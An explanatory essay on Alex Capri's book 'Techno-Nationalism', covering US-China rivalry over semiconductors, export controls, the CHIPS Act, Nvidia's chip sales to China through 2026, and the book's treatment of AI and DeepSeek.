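# Alex Capri's "Techno-Nationalism: How It's Reshaping Trade, Geopolitics and Society" (2024)

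## The book, its author and its central argument

*Techno-Nationalism: How It's Reshaping Trade, Geopolitics and Society* (2024), by Alex Capri, is about the competition between states, above all the United States and China, for control of advanced technology. Capri is an American writer who lives in Singapore and teaches business and public policy at the National University of Singapore. He argues that governments now treat technology as a source of national power, and that supply chains for the most important technologies are therefore dividing into two blocs, one around the United States and one around China, while trade in ordinary goods can continue and may even grow.

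The idea behind techno-nationalism is about two centuries old. Reinert (2025), in *Industrial Policy and National Security*, traces it to Friedrich List, a German publicist who in 1841 urged countries trailing Britain to protect their young manufacturers. List wrote that "power is more important than wealth" because a nation without power will lose whatever wealth it has. Japanese ministers took up his ideas in the 1870s, and "rich nation, strong army" became the country's governing ideology. The political scientist Richard Samuels judges that this ideology brought war and devastation to Japan and the rest of Asia. Citing Capri, Reinert writes that the technologies have since changed and that China is now at the centre.

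### Capri's career and the origins of the book

Capri came to the subject through customs work, first as a trade specialist at the US Treasury and the US Customs Service. According to ECIPE's *Techno-Nationalism*, a podcast interview by a Brussels think tank, he then spent several years in the global trade practice of the accounting firm KPMG, where he became a partner and led the trade and customs business in Asia. His clients were American, European and Japanese companies, many of which were building factories in China.

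He described what he learned there in *Decoding the Techno-Economic Power Struggle, With Alex Capri* (2025), a podcast by ITIF, a Washington think tank for technology policy. In the early 2000s, he recalled, people in boardrooms were already discussing China's five-year plans and its return to greatness. These ambitions grew out of the "century of humiliation", the period from the First Opium War to 1949 in which foreign powers repeatedly defeated China. Capri thinks this memory convinced Chinese leaders that the end justified the means. He also came to see Beijing's protection of local industry, and its demands that foreign investors hand over technology, as "preemptive decoupling", a separation that China began decades before Washington did. He blames the West for thinking about short-term returns while this went on. Some of this may be hindsight, because Capri said the trouble was apparent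 two decades ago, but his host, summarising the book, said Capri had not at first seen what China was doing.

As a graduate student at the London School of Economics in the mid-1990s, Capri admired Francis Fukuyama, who had argued that liberal democracy and markets had no serious rival left. (Capri also credited Fukuyama with a book on the "borderless world", but *The Borderless World* is by the Japanese consultant Kenichi Ohmae.) Capri now writes as a realist. Realists in international relations hold that states compete for power and security with no authority above them, and that trade therefore gives way when it conflicts with security.

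The book grew out of research commissioned by the Hinrich Foundation, an Asia-based philanthropic body concerned with international trade. The Foundation's *The rise of techno-nationalism* (2020) announced that Capri had written three white papers on the theme, beginning with semiconductors and decoupling. Later papers dealt with data, satellites, undersea cables and the AI arms race. In *Techno-Nationalism* (2024), its notice of the launch on 7 November 2024, the Foundation says that the book draws largely on this work. That may explain why Rob Atkinson, the founder of ITIF, found it "almost like an encyclopedia" whose chapters a reader can take separately.

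Wiley had planned a shorter, narrower book. A German bookseller's entry for Capri (2022), *TECHNO-Nationalism*, describes a 352-page hardcover dated 26 May 2022, with two core subjects, semiconductors and data. The book Wiley released as an e-book in October 2024 has 524 pages plus front matter and also covers undersea cables, hypersonic weapons and the space race. Its copyright date is 2025, so some scholars, including Reinert, cite it as "Capri (2025)".

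### A term from the quarrel with Japan

Capri defines techno-nationalism as the view that a state's security, prosperity and social stability depend on the technological strength of its institutions and companies. He used almost the same words before the book came out, in the Association of Foreign Press Correspondents' *The Weaponization of Global Value Chains*, where he spoke of a return to "a kind of mercantilist mindset". Mercantilists in early modern Europe treated trade as a contest in which one state's gain was another's loss. Capri includes social stability, the newest part of the definition, because technology now drives social media and the spread of disinformation.

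The definition describes a belief, but Capri also uses "techno-nationalism" for the policies based on that belief and for the rivalry as a whole. This broad usage is convenient, but it obscures the fact that the belief doesn't have to lead to those policies. A government can accept that its security depends on technology and still conclude that openness is the best way to acquire that technology.

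Capri's term goes back to the Harvard economist Robert Reich. Reinert calls Reich's 1987 article in *The Atlantic* one of the first uses of "techno-nationalism". Reich wrote it amid American alarm about Japan. In October 1986 the Japanese company Fujitsu announced that it was buying Fairchild, a famous American chipmaker, and the sale divided the Reagan administration. Los Angeles Times (1987) reported that "techno-hawks" saw a Japanese plan to take over the American information industry, while White House economists worried about who would finance the national debt if Japanese investors felt unwelcome.

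Reich had little sympathy with the hawks. In *A Plea to Revamp National Psyche*, a Los Angeles Times interview about his 1987 book, he called the administration's punitive duties on Japanese electronics a smoke screen. He said many "American" products were already hybrids. Texas Instruments was making its most advanced chips in Japan, and Motorola was producing chips there through a joint venture. Protection, he argued, would mainly let American firms take a margin as middlemen for Japanese products. He still held this view in 1991, when he argued in *Biting Hands That Feed Us*, a Los Angeles Times extract from his book *The Work of Nations*, that Americans could be better off when foreigners bought their technology companies. Alan Tonelson's essay *The Perils Of Techno-Globalism* names Reich as a leading source of strength for the doctrine opposed to that of the hawks.

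Capri turns a word that Reich used in a dispute into a general description and, at some points, a recommendation. He told his ECIPE interviewer that the old objections to industrial policy need rethinking and that governments will have to subsidise new supply chains. Reich's main fact, that the two rivals' companies are too entangled to separate cleanly, is as true of America and China today as it was of America and Japan. This raises the question of why Capri's conclusion should differ from Reich's.

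Capri's account suggests why China differs from Japan in the 1980s. He points to China's economic model, which is at odds with the American one, its growing military power and its link, through Russia, with the war in Ukraine. Japan was an ally that relied on the United States for its defence, and it complied when the Americans insisted in 1986 on minimum prices and export limits for Japanese chips. China has no comparable reason to yield. This distinction seems sound, but the Japanese case also contains a warning for techno-nationalists. Reinert cites the economist Douglas Irwin's finding that Japanese chipmakers benefited from the export limits. The limits also encouraged Taiwanese and South Korean firms to enter the market.

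### The six elements

Capri divides techno-nationalism into six elements. He went through them in both podcasts, in nearly the same terms. (The ECIPE transcript evidently passed through a chatbot, since two offers to continue editing are still sitting in Capri's answers, so its exact phrasing may not be his.)

Capri starts with the weaponisation of supply chains, in which governments use export controls, sanctions and investment screening to keep strategic technology from rivals. Export controls ban the sale of listed goods to foreign buyers or require a licence for it. American firms, for example, need a licence to sell controlled goods to any organisation on the US entity list, so a Chinese company added to the list can suddenly lose its American suppliers of those goods. He extends the idea to data flows and to people, whose skills or nationality may become grounds for a restriction.

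A country that loses a supplier, or fears losing one, has good reason to depend on it less, whether by de-risking or by decoupling. De-risking means spreading purchases across suppliers and removing bottlenecks, which companies have always done. Strategic decoupling means cutting ties altogether in critical technologies. Capri's main example is Xi Jinping's drive for self-sufficiency, which Capri thinks successive rounds of American controls have only strengthened.

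Production then has to move home (re-shoring) or to trusted partner countries (friend-shoring). The American CHIPS Act of 2022 supports re-shoring by subsidising chip factories on US soil. Capri expects this kind of restructuring to take five to ten years.

The fourth element is state-funded innovation, which Capri often calls "innovation mercantilism", a phrase he credits to Atkinson. Governments pay for research in chosen industries and compete for the people who can do it. An early American example was SEMATECH, a chip-manufacturing consortium that the Pentagon's research agency supported from 1988, when Japan supplied more than half of the world's semiconductors. Reinert puts the eventual subsidy at $500 million.

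Tech diplomacy means pursuing these aims jointly with other governments. Capri credits the Biden administration with building partnerships on semiconductors and critical minerals, and he told ITIF that he had not been prepared for the abandonment of allies under the second Trump administration. To smaller states, such diplomacy can look more like pressure. Capri's example is G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates that had to choose between American and Chinese partners.

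The last element is the hybrid cold war, by which Capri means the tradecraft, cyber theft and disinformation that take place while companies from both sides continue to do business. Wiley gives the example of undersea cables, which carry the world's internet traffic and are exposed to espionage and sabotage.

This last item is the setting in which the other five occur, as Capri says. His causal order for the early elements, in which weaponisation leads to decoupling and decoupling to re-shoring, is more open to dispute. If China was already practising "preemptive decoupling" two decades ago, the sequence did not begin with American export controls, and a Chinese official could tell the same story with the other side moving first. The elements are probably better read as policies that provoke one another, with no fixed starting point.

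### Twelve technologies and a feedback loop

Capri singles out twelve foundational technologies, or "power multipliers", that other advanced technology depends on. In the two interviews he names semiconductors, artificial intelligence, quantum technologies, hypersonics (flight at more than five times the speed of sound), biotechnology, aerospace, advanced energy systems, and sensing and timing technologies. Semiconductors, which process and store data in electronic devices, come first because the others need them.

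Capri attributes the growth of such technologies to what he calls the technology feedback loop, in which government, defence institutions, universities and private firms work together. The state backs long projects that a free market would not have funded, and each advance makes the next one easier. In the ECIPE interview, Capri traced the pattern from the Dutch East India Company through the First World War, which he called a war of chemists and engineers. He said Boeing and General Motors benefited in this way from the Cold War and the space race, as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and SpaceX do from government contracts today. If the loop works as he describes, the gap between the leading country and one that falls behind will keep growing.

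These examples are all successes, and the overall record is more mixed. Samuels, whose work Reinert reviews, distinguishes "spin-off", in which military spending produces technology with civilian uses, from "spin-away", in which military and civilian technology diverge, and he doubts that armed forces are mainly agents of innovation. The chip programmes of the 1970s illustrate the difference. Japan started a programme in 1976 that served its commercial manufacturers. The United States responded in 1979 with a programme that limited contractors' commercial use of their work, and Japanese firms took the lead over the following decade. Reich complained in 1982 that the Pentagon and NASA had no interest in whether new products sold. Japan also invested in defence research throughout, but its defence industry operated within a commercial economy. Capri's loop therefore seems a plausible account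 of what can happen when the four partners share an interest in the result, though public money and a military customer do not guarantee it.

### Why the world economy reorganises

The book's main argument starts from the claim that the recent era of open trade was exceptional. Capri called it "a very serendipitous kind of three decades", in which several favourable conditions happened to coincide. (The Asian Century Institute's summary of the book, *Techno-nationalism* (2025), gives a shorter period, 1990 to 2010.) During those years companies placed each stage of production wherever it was cheapest, so strategic rivals came to rely on each other's factories.

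That arrangement lasted only as long as governments ignored the differences between the American and Chinese economic models. Once they began to see dependence on a rival as a danger, they weighed security and resilience as well as cost. Capri argues that full self-sufficiency is out of reach because no single country can hold the whole semiconductor supply chain. States therefore need partners, and they are forming blocs, with China and Russia on one side and the G7 countries and their partners on the other. He calls this a reorganisation and rejects the idea that full deglobalisation is under way.

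The division applies to only part of trade. Capri described to ITIF a world economy with three layers. The top layer is strategic goods, whose supply chains continue to split in two. The middle layer is a grey zone of thousands of dual-use products, which have both civilian and military applications. These are still traded in large volumes, although a crisis over Taiwan could end that overnight. The bottom layer is food, drink and simple consumer electronics, whose origin matters to few governments. Total trade could rise even as supply chains for strategic goods split.

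The model is attractive because it reconciles hostile policy with heavy trade. Its weakness is that politicians draw the lines between the layers and can redraw them. Capri gave the interview on 18 April 2025, when American tariffs on Chinese goods were well above 100 percent and covered far more than strategic technology. Atkinson said that this amounted to about 90 percent decoupling. Capri hoped for a negotiated reduction, but he conceded that tariffs that high would lead to rapid decoupling in almost everything if they lasted. The two governments cut the rates sharply in May. Even so, the episode showed that the safety of the bottom layer depends on politicians' restraint, which the theory gives no strong reason to expect.

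The division into two blocs is also less firm than it first appears. In the ECIPE interview, Capri expected the ties between America and Europe to hold in the long run. But he described to ITIF a world that "fractures" into several groupings, with Europe and Canada trying to revive rule-based trade and the United States left outside. Both forecasts could be right at different times, but they have quite different implications for a company deciding where to put a factory.

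### Coexistence and "permanent losers"

Scholars of international relations have long asked whether such a world stays peaceful. Joseph Nye, writing with Robert Keohane in *Power and Interdependence* (1977), argued that dense economic ties between countries make military force a poor tool for dealing with each other. Graham Allison was more pessimistic. In *Destined for War* (2017), he examined sixteen cases in which a rising power challenged a ruling one and found that twelve had ended in war. He named this pattern the Thucydides Trap, after the Greek historian.

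Capri's position lies between theirs. He argues that interdependence did not prevent the rivalry between Washington and Beijing, and that it gave each of them something to use against the other. Keohane and Nye also held that the less dependent partner gains power over the more dependent one. But Capri does not treat war as the natural outcome. He asks whether the two countries can reach "competitive coexistence", a messy and drawn-out rivalry in which they keep trading, and concludes that nobody knows. Atkinson, by contrast, called the contest a "mixed martial arts battle to the death".

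Wiley's description of the book is closer to Atkinson's tone. The publisher warns that countries left behind in this contest "risk becoming permanent losers" and that the results could be disastrous. This is partly compatible with coexistence, because trade can make both countries richer even though only one can lead in quantum computing or hypersonic flight. Capri can hold that the gains from trade will survive while the contest for technological leadership gets harsher, and he does say that the consequences for those left behind are more serious than they used to be.

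"Permanent" is harder to defend, and the phrase is best treated as the publisher's. The feedback loop explains why a lag might grow, but many countries and companies have caught up before, including Meiji Japan and the Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers that entered the market in the 1980s. Capri himself wonders whether open-source technology could give more room to "middle-tier" countries, those outside the core of either bloc.

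### The plan of the book and the effects on society

The contents list of Capri's *Techno-nationalism* has 29 chapters in four parts. Part I sets out the elements of techno-nationalism in chapters on the feedback loop, decoupling, export controls and chips. Part II covers the "undercurrents and power-multipliers", including Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, as well as AI, quantum technologies, space and autonomous weapons. Part III covers climate, clean technology and agriculture, and Part IV covers universities, innovation, India, finance and diplomacy. Capri told ITIF that nearly all of the twelve technologies have a chapter each, but the coverage is uneven, with five chapter titles on semiconductors and none on sensing and timing.

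The book deals with the "society" of its subtitle mostly in the later parts. The internet is the clearest example, with a chapter each on undersea cables and satellite networks. According to the 2022 description of the shorter edition, governments disagree about privacy, censorship and surveillance and block one another's apps and data, which splinters the World Wide Web. In the 2024 description, Wiley says that financial markets, academia and research are also dividing around American and Chinese spheres of influence. Another chapter covers data and biotechnology together, and one covers food security.

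These subjects test the broadest part of his definition, the claim that technological strength supports social stability. The picture of two opposed blocs is less helpful here. Capri told ITIF that governments can use technology in anti-democratic ways in democracies as well as under what he calls techno-authoritarian regimes. This is one reason he wants allies to agree on rules for new technologies while they develop them. If he is right, a country could lead in all twelve technologies and still be less stable at home.

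## Chips, Huawei and the companies that trade with both sides

Semiconductors come first on Capri's list of twelve foundational technologies because the other eleven depend on them. A hypersonic missile needs chips to steer, a gene sequencer needs them to turn chemical signals into data, and developers train large AI models on tens of thousands of them at once. A government that can cut off a rival's supply of advanced chips can therefore slow that rival in many fields with one measure.

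### Chokepoints in the supply chain

Such a cut-off is feasible because very few companies can do the hardest steps in chipmaking. Firms like Nvidia and Apple design advanced chips but own no chip factories, so they send most of their designs to TSMC, a contract manufacturer in Taiwan, which builds billions of transistors onto each chip. The central step is lithography, which uses light to project the circuit pattern onto a silicon wafer. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, sells machines that use it.

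Capri calls these narrow points chokepoints. In *Alex Capri Interview*, a conversation with the US-ASEAN Business Council, Capri (2025) estimated that the United States and a handful of friendly countries, such as the Netherlands and Japan, were 10 to 15 years ahead in the supply chains for the most advanced chips. He said the lead would last until somebody else built the "insanely complex" machinery or found another way to mass-produce such chips.

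Washington can restrict foreign suppliers through the foreign direct product rule, which applies American export law to goods made abroad with American technology. Almost every advanced chip factory uses American tools, so the rule covers TSMC. Washington has relied more on diplomacy to restrict ASML, and the Dutch government has kept the company's EUV machines out of China since 2019.

Esposito and Sergi (2026), in *Technology Restrictions Have Become a Central Instrument of Economic Statecraft*, consider chipmaking equipment perhaps the most genuine chokepoint in the contest, but they describe a large gap in the restrictions. ASML is still allowed to sell most Chinese factories its older machines, which use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light. In 2023 China bought twice as much advanced lithography equipment from the Netherlands as it had the year before, and in 2024 its purchases doubled again.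 ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron also still service the machines they have already delivered, and inspectors need permission from the Chinese authorities to see how a factory uses them.

### Huawei and the Mate 60

Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones and telecommunications equipment, was the first big test of these controls. In May 2019 the United States put the company on its entity list, which cut it off from American suppliers. Huawei could still design its own processors and have TSMC make them. Washington blocked this in 2020 by widening the foreign direct product rule, and TSMC stopped deliveries that September. Huawei then sold Honor, its budget phone brand, and its revenue fell by almost 29 percent in 2021.

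In August 2023, while the American commerce secretary was visiting China, Huawei put a new phone on sale, the Mate 60 Pro. The Canadian firm TechInsights took one apart and found a 7-nanometre processor from SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker. Capri uses the phone as an illustration in the book. ("7-nanometre" is the name of a manufacturing generation and no longer measures anything on the chip. Lower numbers mean more transistors in the same area.)

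SMIC had no EUV machine, so it used DUV machines and exposed the same layer of the chip several times with different patterns, which together produce finer lines than one exposure can. Each extra exposure takes time and can be misaligned, so costs rise and the yield, the share of usable chips on a wafer, tends to fall.

The phone did show that China could make 7-nanometre chips despite being denied EUV machines. This should have surprised people less than it did, because TSMC had also used DUV machines to make its first 7-nanometre chips in 2018. SMIC did the same five years later, with equipment it could legally buy. That is evidence of a gap in the controls, but only weak evidence that China could do without foreign suppliers. One phone also doesn't show what its processor cost or how many SMIC could make.

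Later evidence suggests that the controls have had most effect on cost and quantity. SMIC has reportedly reached 5 nanometres with DUV machines, but Esposito and Sergi describe low yields and high costs. Bresnick (2026), in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, cites reports that Huawei will produce only 750,000 of its newest AI chips this year, which amounts to less than 1 percent of the computing capacity that its American competitors produce. He regards export controls as a "delaying tactic", which is a more modest claim than that they stop a rival.

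Capri's estimate of 10 to 15 years looks too long if it refers to generations of chips, since the Mate 60's processor was about five years behind TSMC. It is easier to defend for chipmaking machinery. ASML needed roughly two decades to turn EUV research into a machine for mass production, and Esposito and Sergi call China's own EUV prototypes a long shot. They also warn that the belief that restrictions can keep a gap from narrowing "has repeatedly proved optimistic".

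### Bringing factories home

The United States depends on TSMC too, and a war over Taiwan would cut off chip supplies to American companies along with everyone else. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 was meant to reduce that dependence. According to Capri's book, the act was worth US$280 billion, including US$52 billion for chips, and was followed by over US$300 billion in private investment.

Most of the US$280 billion in the CHIPS and Science Act was permission to spend on general scientific research, and Congress still had to provide the money year by year. The chip money was more certain, and about US$39 billion of it went into incentives for factories, including TSMC's in Arizona, Samsung's in Texas and Intel's in Ohio.

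By mid-2025 the private total had grown to more than US$500 billion in announced projects, according to the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chipmakers. TSMC alone had raised its planned investment in Arizona to US$165 billion. Congress increased the tax credit for chip factories from 25 to 35 percent in July 2025, and a month later the Trump administration agreed to turn Intel's unpaid grants into a government stake of about 10 percent in the company.

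Some of the announced factories are not yet producing chips. TSMC's first Arizona factory began volume production in late 2024, but Intel has postponed its first Ohio factory to 2030 or 2031. That would be eight or nine years after the CHIPS Act, near the upper end of the five to ten years that Capri allows for this kind of restructuring.

### The state–firm grey zone

The US government owns a tenth of Intel and also decides what Intel may export. Capri calls this kind of relationship the state–firm grey zone, in which companies are both partners and adversaries of the governments they deal with. He told the US-ASEAN Business Council that big technology firms and governments have "symbiotic relationships" because states need the firms to build AI infrastructure, and that tensions follow when the same states try to regulate them.

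In August 2025, Capri (2025), in *How Nvidia CEO became a US-China middleman and changed everything*, pointed out that Microsoft and Amazon run separate, closed cloud systems for the National Security Agency and the CIA. SpaceX launches American intelligence satellites, and its Starlink network sells broadband around the world while hosting missile-tracking technology for the US government. Foreign customers of these companies are therefore also dealing indirectly with the American defence establishment, and Chinese customers and the governments of countries caught between the US and China have good reason to take that into account.

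### What belongs in which layer

Capri's later three-layer model of trade, which he described to ITIF, places such companies' products in different layers. An EUV machine belongs in the top layer, with the strategic goods whose supply chains divide. The bottom layer holds goods whose origin doesn't matter for security, such as the salad shooter, an electric vegetable slicer that Atkinson used as his example of a cheap Chinese export.

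The middle layer, dual-use goods that a government can ban overnight, is harder to picture, but Nvidia supplied an example in the week of the interview. The company had designed the H20, a slowed-down AI processor, to stay within American limits, and it was selling the chip in China in large volumes. On 15 April 2025 it disclosed that Washington now required a licence. It took a charge of US$4.5 billion, mostly for stock and orders that it could no longer use. Capri spoke to ITIF three days later. (He calls this middle layer a "gray zone" as well, which invites confusion with the state–firm grey zone. One is a class of goods and the other a relationship.)

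Capri thinks supply-chain managers will "earn their money" in the middle layer. In the short run, he expects companies with high sunk costs in China to lose, since they now have to move for political reasons, and some will have to leave altogether. He expects gains for cybersecurity firms and for the businesses that build, insure and finance the replacement supply chains. He also thinks companies will need to be able to trace their goods, a prediction that has held up well.

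Capri's list of losers is too short. Nvidia has its chips made in Taiwan and has no great investment in Chinese factories to write off, but it stood to lose customers in a market that its chief executive, Jensen Huang, once estimated could be worth US$50 billion a year. A company in that position can't solve its problem by moving a factory, so it has a strong reason to lobby.

### Nvidia as go-between

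Huang lobbied with unusual success. He met President Trump at the White House on 10 July 2025, and the administration soon agreed to let the H20 back into China. Rhodium Group, a research firm, said Nvidia had gone, for the time being, from "chief target" of American technology controls to their "chief influencer".

Capri wrote about this reversal in an August article for *The Straits Times*, which his university, NUS, republished. Nvidia had just become the first company worth more than US$4 trillion and held over 80 percent of the world market for AI chips. Capri described Huang as an unofficial intermediary who travelled between the two capitals and served as a sounding board for both governments. Capri also thought China had helped Huang's case by restricting exports of rare earths, the metals that chipmakers and most other high-tech industries need.

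Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, defended the sales by arguing that Chinese developers would come to rely on American technology and give up trying to replace it. Capri was unconvinced, and said the H20 decision would be "a major coup for China's techno nationalists" if it stood. He suspected commercial pressure, and he worried that a few executives with direct access to the president were displacing the officials who normally assess such decisions. He also argued that Beijing had learned to use American companies' interests to get what it wanted.

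Washington let its decision to allow H20 sales to China stand, but The National (2025) reported that the White House wanted 15 percent of the proceeds and might apply the idea to other companies. Critics called the arrangement a "reverse tariff". In China, regulators summoned Nvidia on 31 July over "serious security issues", according to Asia News Network's *China can buy Nvidia H20 chips again* (2025), and the *People's Daily* asked the next day how anyone could trust the company. In September the Cyberspace Administration banned companies from buying the H20, as Leevi Saari recounts in *The Rise and Fall of Nvidia's Geopolitical Strategy* (2025).

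So Huang's success, if it was one, brought little benefit. He had won over Washington, but Beijing still saw him as an adversary. Capri was right about the influence of executives in Washington, though he seems to have overestimated how much Beijing wanted the chips.

### The H200 decision

In December 2025 the administration went much further, announcing that it would allow sales of the H200, a chip with more than six times the H20's raw processing speed. Under the previous rules, license applications for the H200 had faced a presumption of denial. In January 2026 the Commerce Department moved to case-by-case review, with conditions that Esposito and Sergi describe. An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips before export. Shipments to China may not exceed half of what Nvidia sells to American customers, and the Treasury collects a 25 percent tariff when the chips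 pass through the United States on their way from Taiwan.

Chinese technology companies reportedly ordered more than two million H200s for 2026. Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, warned Congress that the sales would "supercharge Beijing's military modernization". The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced a bill that would give both chambers 30 days to block any licence for such sales and would ban the sale of stronger chips.

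In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of the chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). The American side does not appear to have been the obstacle, since The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said Kessler had pressed his staff to speed up approvals.

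Beijing was mainly the obstacle, because it rationed imports. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent in August. Washington had reportedly licensed up to 100,000 chips for each company, but most had to stay outside the mainland. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), several large internet companies had about 10,000 chips each by November, while some 600,000 more were in Hong Kong awaiting Chinese approval.

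Bresnick's account of Chinese policy helps explain this. He thinks Beijing wants both access to the best foreign chips for advanced research and a protected market for its own producers. It has told data-centre operators to buy more than half of their chips from Chinese suppliers, and chip factories to buy half of their tools domestically. Letting several large companies each import about 10,000 H200s serves the first aim without undermining the second.

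This also bears on an old dispute about whether export controls backfire. Capri thinks they have, and Esposito and Sergi say that each American reversal speeds up China's drive for self-sufficiency. Bresnick replies that Beijing identified chips as a weakness over a decade ago and knows that Washington could cut it off at any time, so stricter controls now would add little to its determination. The H200 episode supports Bresnick's view of present policy, since China kept protecting its chipmakers when the Americans relaxed their controls, but it can't show whether the earlier controls led Beijing to behave this way.

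### The autumn of 2026

Huang's role as a go-between then became a liability. On 29 October 2026 *The New York Times* reported that American intelligence officials believed Alice Huang, a Chinese executive linked to the Singapore data-centre company Megaspeed, had been passing information to Beijing. It also reported suspicions that Megaspeed had diverted Nvidia chips to China. *AI and spies* (2026), a timeline of the affair, records that China's foreign ministry called the spying allegations baseless and accused Washington of using them as a pretext for a technological "blockade".

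Jensen Huang, whose personal ties to the executive branch had come under scrutiny, resigned on 12 November. Nvidia named its finance chief, Colette Kress, as interim chief executive and appointed its first board chair. *The Jensen Huang and Nvidia controversy* (Betz, 2026) reports that Huang returned as chief executive after eleven days and was facing questions in Congress. Capri had warned in 2025 that policy made through personal access would become erratic as individuals came and went, although he considered Huang a far better diplomat than Elon Musk.

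During Huang's absence, Kress announced that Nvidia had stopped shipping licensed data-centre chips of the H200's generation to China. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. Nvidia had sold US$2.4 billion worth of these chips there in the quarter to 25 October. At that rate, a year's sales would be less than a fifth of Huang's US$50 billion. The new chair, Harvey Jones, told analysts that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). Nvidia also set up a board committee on national security and export controls, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

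In the same week, the Commerce Department tightened the rules on remote access. Chinese companies had been using advanced American chips without importing them, by renting time in data centres abroad. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that since 19 November exporters need a licence if they know a data centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance (a measure of chip speed), or roughly 760 H200s. Data centres above the threshold that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence.

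The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export-control bureau. Days earlier, the treasury secretary had said that Commerce was late in restricting chip exports to Megaspeed. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reported that Trump suggested Lutnick may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China. These events fit Capri's complaint that ad hoc dealing was displacing the usual channels.

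### How steady is the bifurcation?

Capri told ITIF that strategic supply chains would be much more decoupled within five years. Less than two years into that period, they have moved roughly in that direction, but unevenly. Between April 2025 and November 2026, Washington restricted the H20 chip, allowed its export for a fee, licensed a far stronger chip and then closed a different route to the same computing power. Morrison Foerster's lawyers still see a clear long-term trend towards wider controls since 2022, "albeit in fits and starts".

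Capri expected bifurcation to continue when Washington banned chip sales to China, and in August 2025 he expected it to continue when Washington allowed them. His forecast needs a reason why both policies would lead to the same result. The H200 case suggests one that Capri did not spell out. Either government can stop trade in a strategic good on its own. Chinese companies wanted the chips and Nvidia wanted to sell them, so the market was pulling the two sides together.

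So far, the split has affected legal sales of chips more than their use. Bresnick notes that ByteDance and Alibaba have trained AI models on advanced American chips in other countries, and smugglers supply more. The split will deepen if the November rule works, but if buyers get around it as they did earlier rules, China will keep depending on American chips that Nvidia can't openly sell it.

Capri did not foresee the second Trump administration's neglect of allies, which he called a big mistake in the ITIF interview. That neglect matters more for chips than for most goods, because the Dutch and the Japanese make machines that the United States can't replace. In February 2026 the administration withdrew a draft rule on worldwide AI chip sales, and Esposito and Sergi read the withdrawal as discomfort with the joint controls that the Biden team had been negotiating. Congress has taken up bills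 to compel the Netherlands and Japan to match American restrictions. According to Esposito and Sergi, the bills reflect a fear that Washington's leverage over the two countries' equipment makers is weakening.

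## What the book says about artificial intelligence

Washington restricts the sale of advanced chips mainly because developers need them for artificial intelligence. Capri treats AI as especially important among the twelve foundational technologies because it speeds up work in the others. He also writes that nearly all technology has both civil and military uses, and that its effects depend on what people do with it.

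### The chapters on AI

The book's free sample ends in chapter 1, so the contents list is the best public guide to the later chapters. Chapter 13, "The AI Arms Race", is about 14 pages long and has sections on a drug designed by AI, weapons, cyberwarfare, the United States and China as "AI superpowers", deepfakes and the "chip wars". Chapter 19, on drones, robots and autonomous weapons, is slightly shorter. Its headings include the war in Ukraine, Turkish and Iranian drones, and the ethics of lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human operator. The book gives chips far more space, about 40 pages across three consecutive chapters.

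The book has no chapter on AI systems escaping human control. Capri later warned, in *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?* (2026), that very capable AI could threaten humanity's survival, and that faulty or compromised AI could start or expand a war.

The earlier work closest to chapter 13 is Capri (2023), *AI arms race shakes tech, trade, and truth*, a paper for the Hinrich Foundation that credited the American lead in AI to innovation. According to the Foundation's summary, about 4,600 American AI companies were newly funded from 2003 to 2022, about 3.5 times as many as in China, though these figures match those in Stanford's AI Index for 2013 to 2022. In this account, China could still catch up by using slightly older chips, buying on the black market, developing its own talent or breaking up the coalition that controls the technology. Chinese companies have since used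 both weaker chips and smuggled ones.

### The semiconductor–AI nexus

Capri calls the dependence of advanced AI on advanced chips the "semiconductor–AI nexus". He set out the argument most fully in his interview with ECIPE. The United States, Japan, the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea control advanced chips, and as long as they do, he said, they will hold "disproportionate power" that they can use strategically.

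The first premise has held up well. Training a model takes a lot of computing power because developers run huge amounts of data through it and adjust billions of parameters, and every use of the trained model takes more. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank on security policy, reports that chip production now limits how fast companies can add computing power for AI. New factories take years to build, so supply can't catch up quickly. CNAS concludes that the shortage gives the United States more leverage.

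The second premise is also largely true, as the chokepoints in chipmaking show. South Korea belongs on Capri's list because its companies make most of the fast memory that AI processors use.

The step from these premises to power over AI is weaker because it assumes that the five countries act together, which they have only partly done. It also assumes that whoever controls the chips can control what developers make with them, but a trained model is much easier to copy than a chip factory. The Chinese company DeepSeek made the second problem hard to ignore.

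### What Capri made of DeepSeek

DeepSeek released R1, a model that worked through problems step by step, in January 2025. It performed nearly as well as the best American models of the time, and DeepSeek published its weights (the trained parameters) so that anyone could download and run it. The company had put the cost of the final training run for V3, the model R1 was built on, at about US$5.6 million. That run used 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, which were made for export, like the later H20. Investors feared that AI might need fewer chips, and Nvidia lost almost US$600 billion in market value in one day.

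The US-ASEAN Business Council asked Capri a month later whether countries could now do without the most advanced chips. He said that would be "a game changer", because the threat to cut off a country's chips loses its force if the country can build good AI without them. But he doubted that DeepSeek had shown this was possible. He said the company had stockpiled 10,000 Nvidia chips and used distillation, in which developers train a new model on the output of a stronger one.

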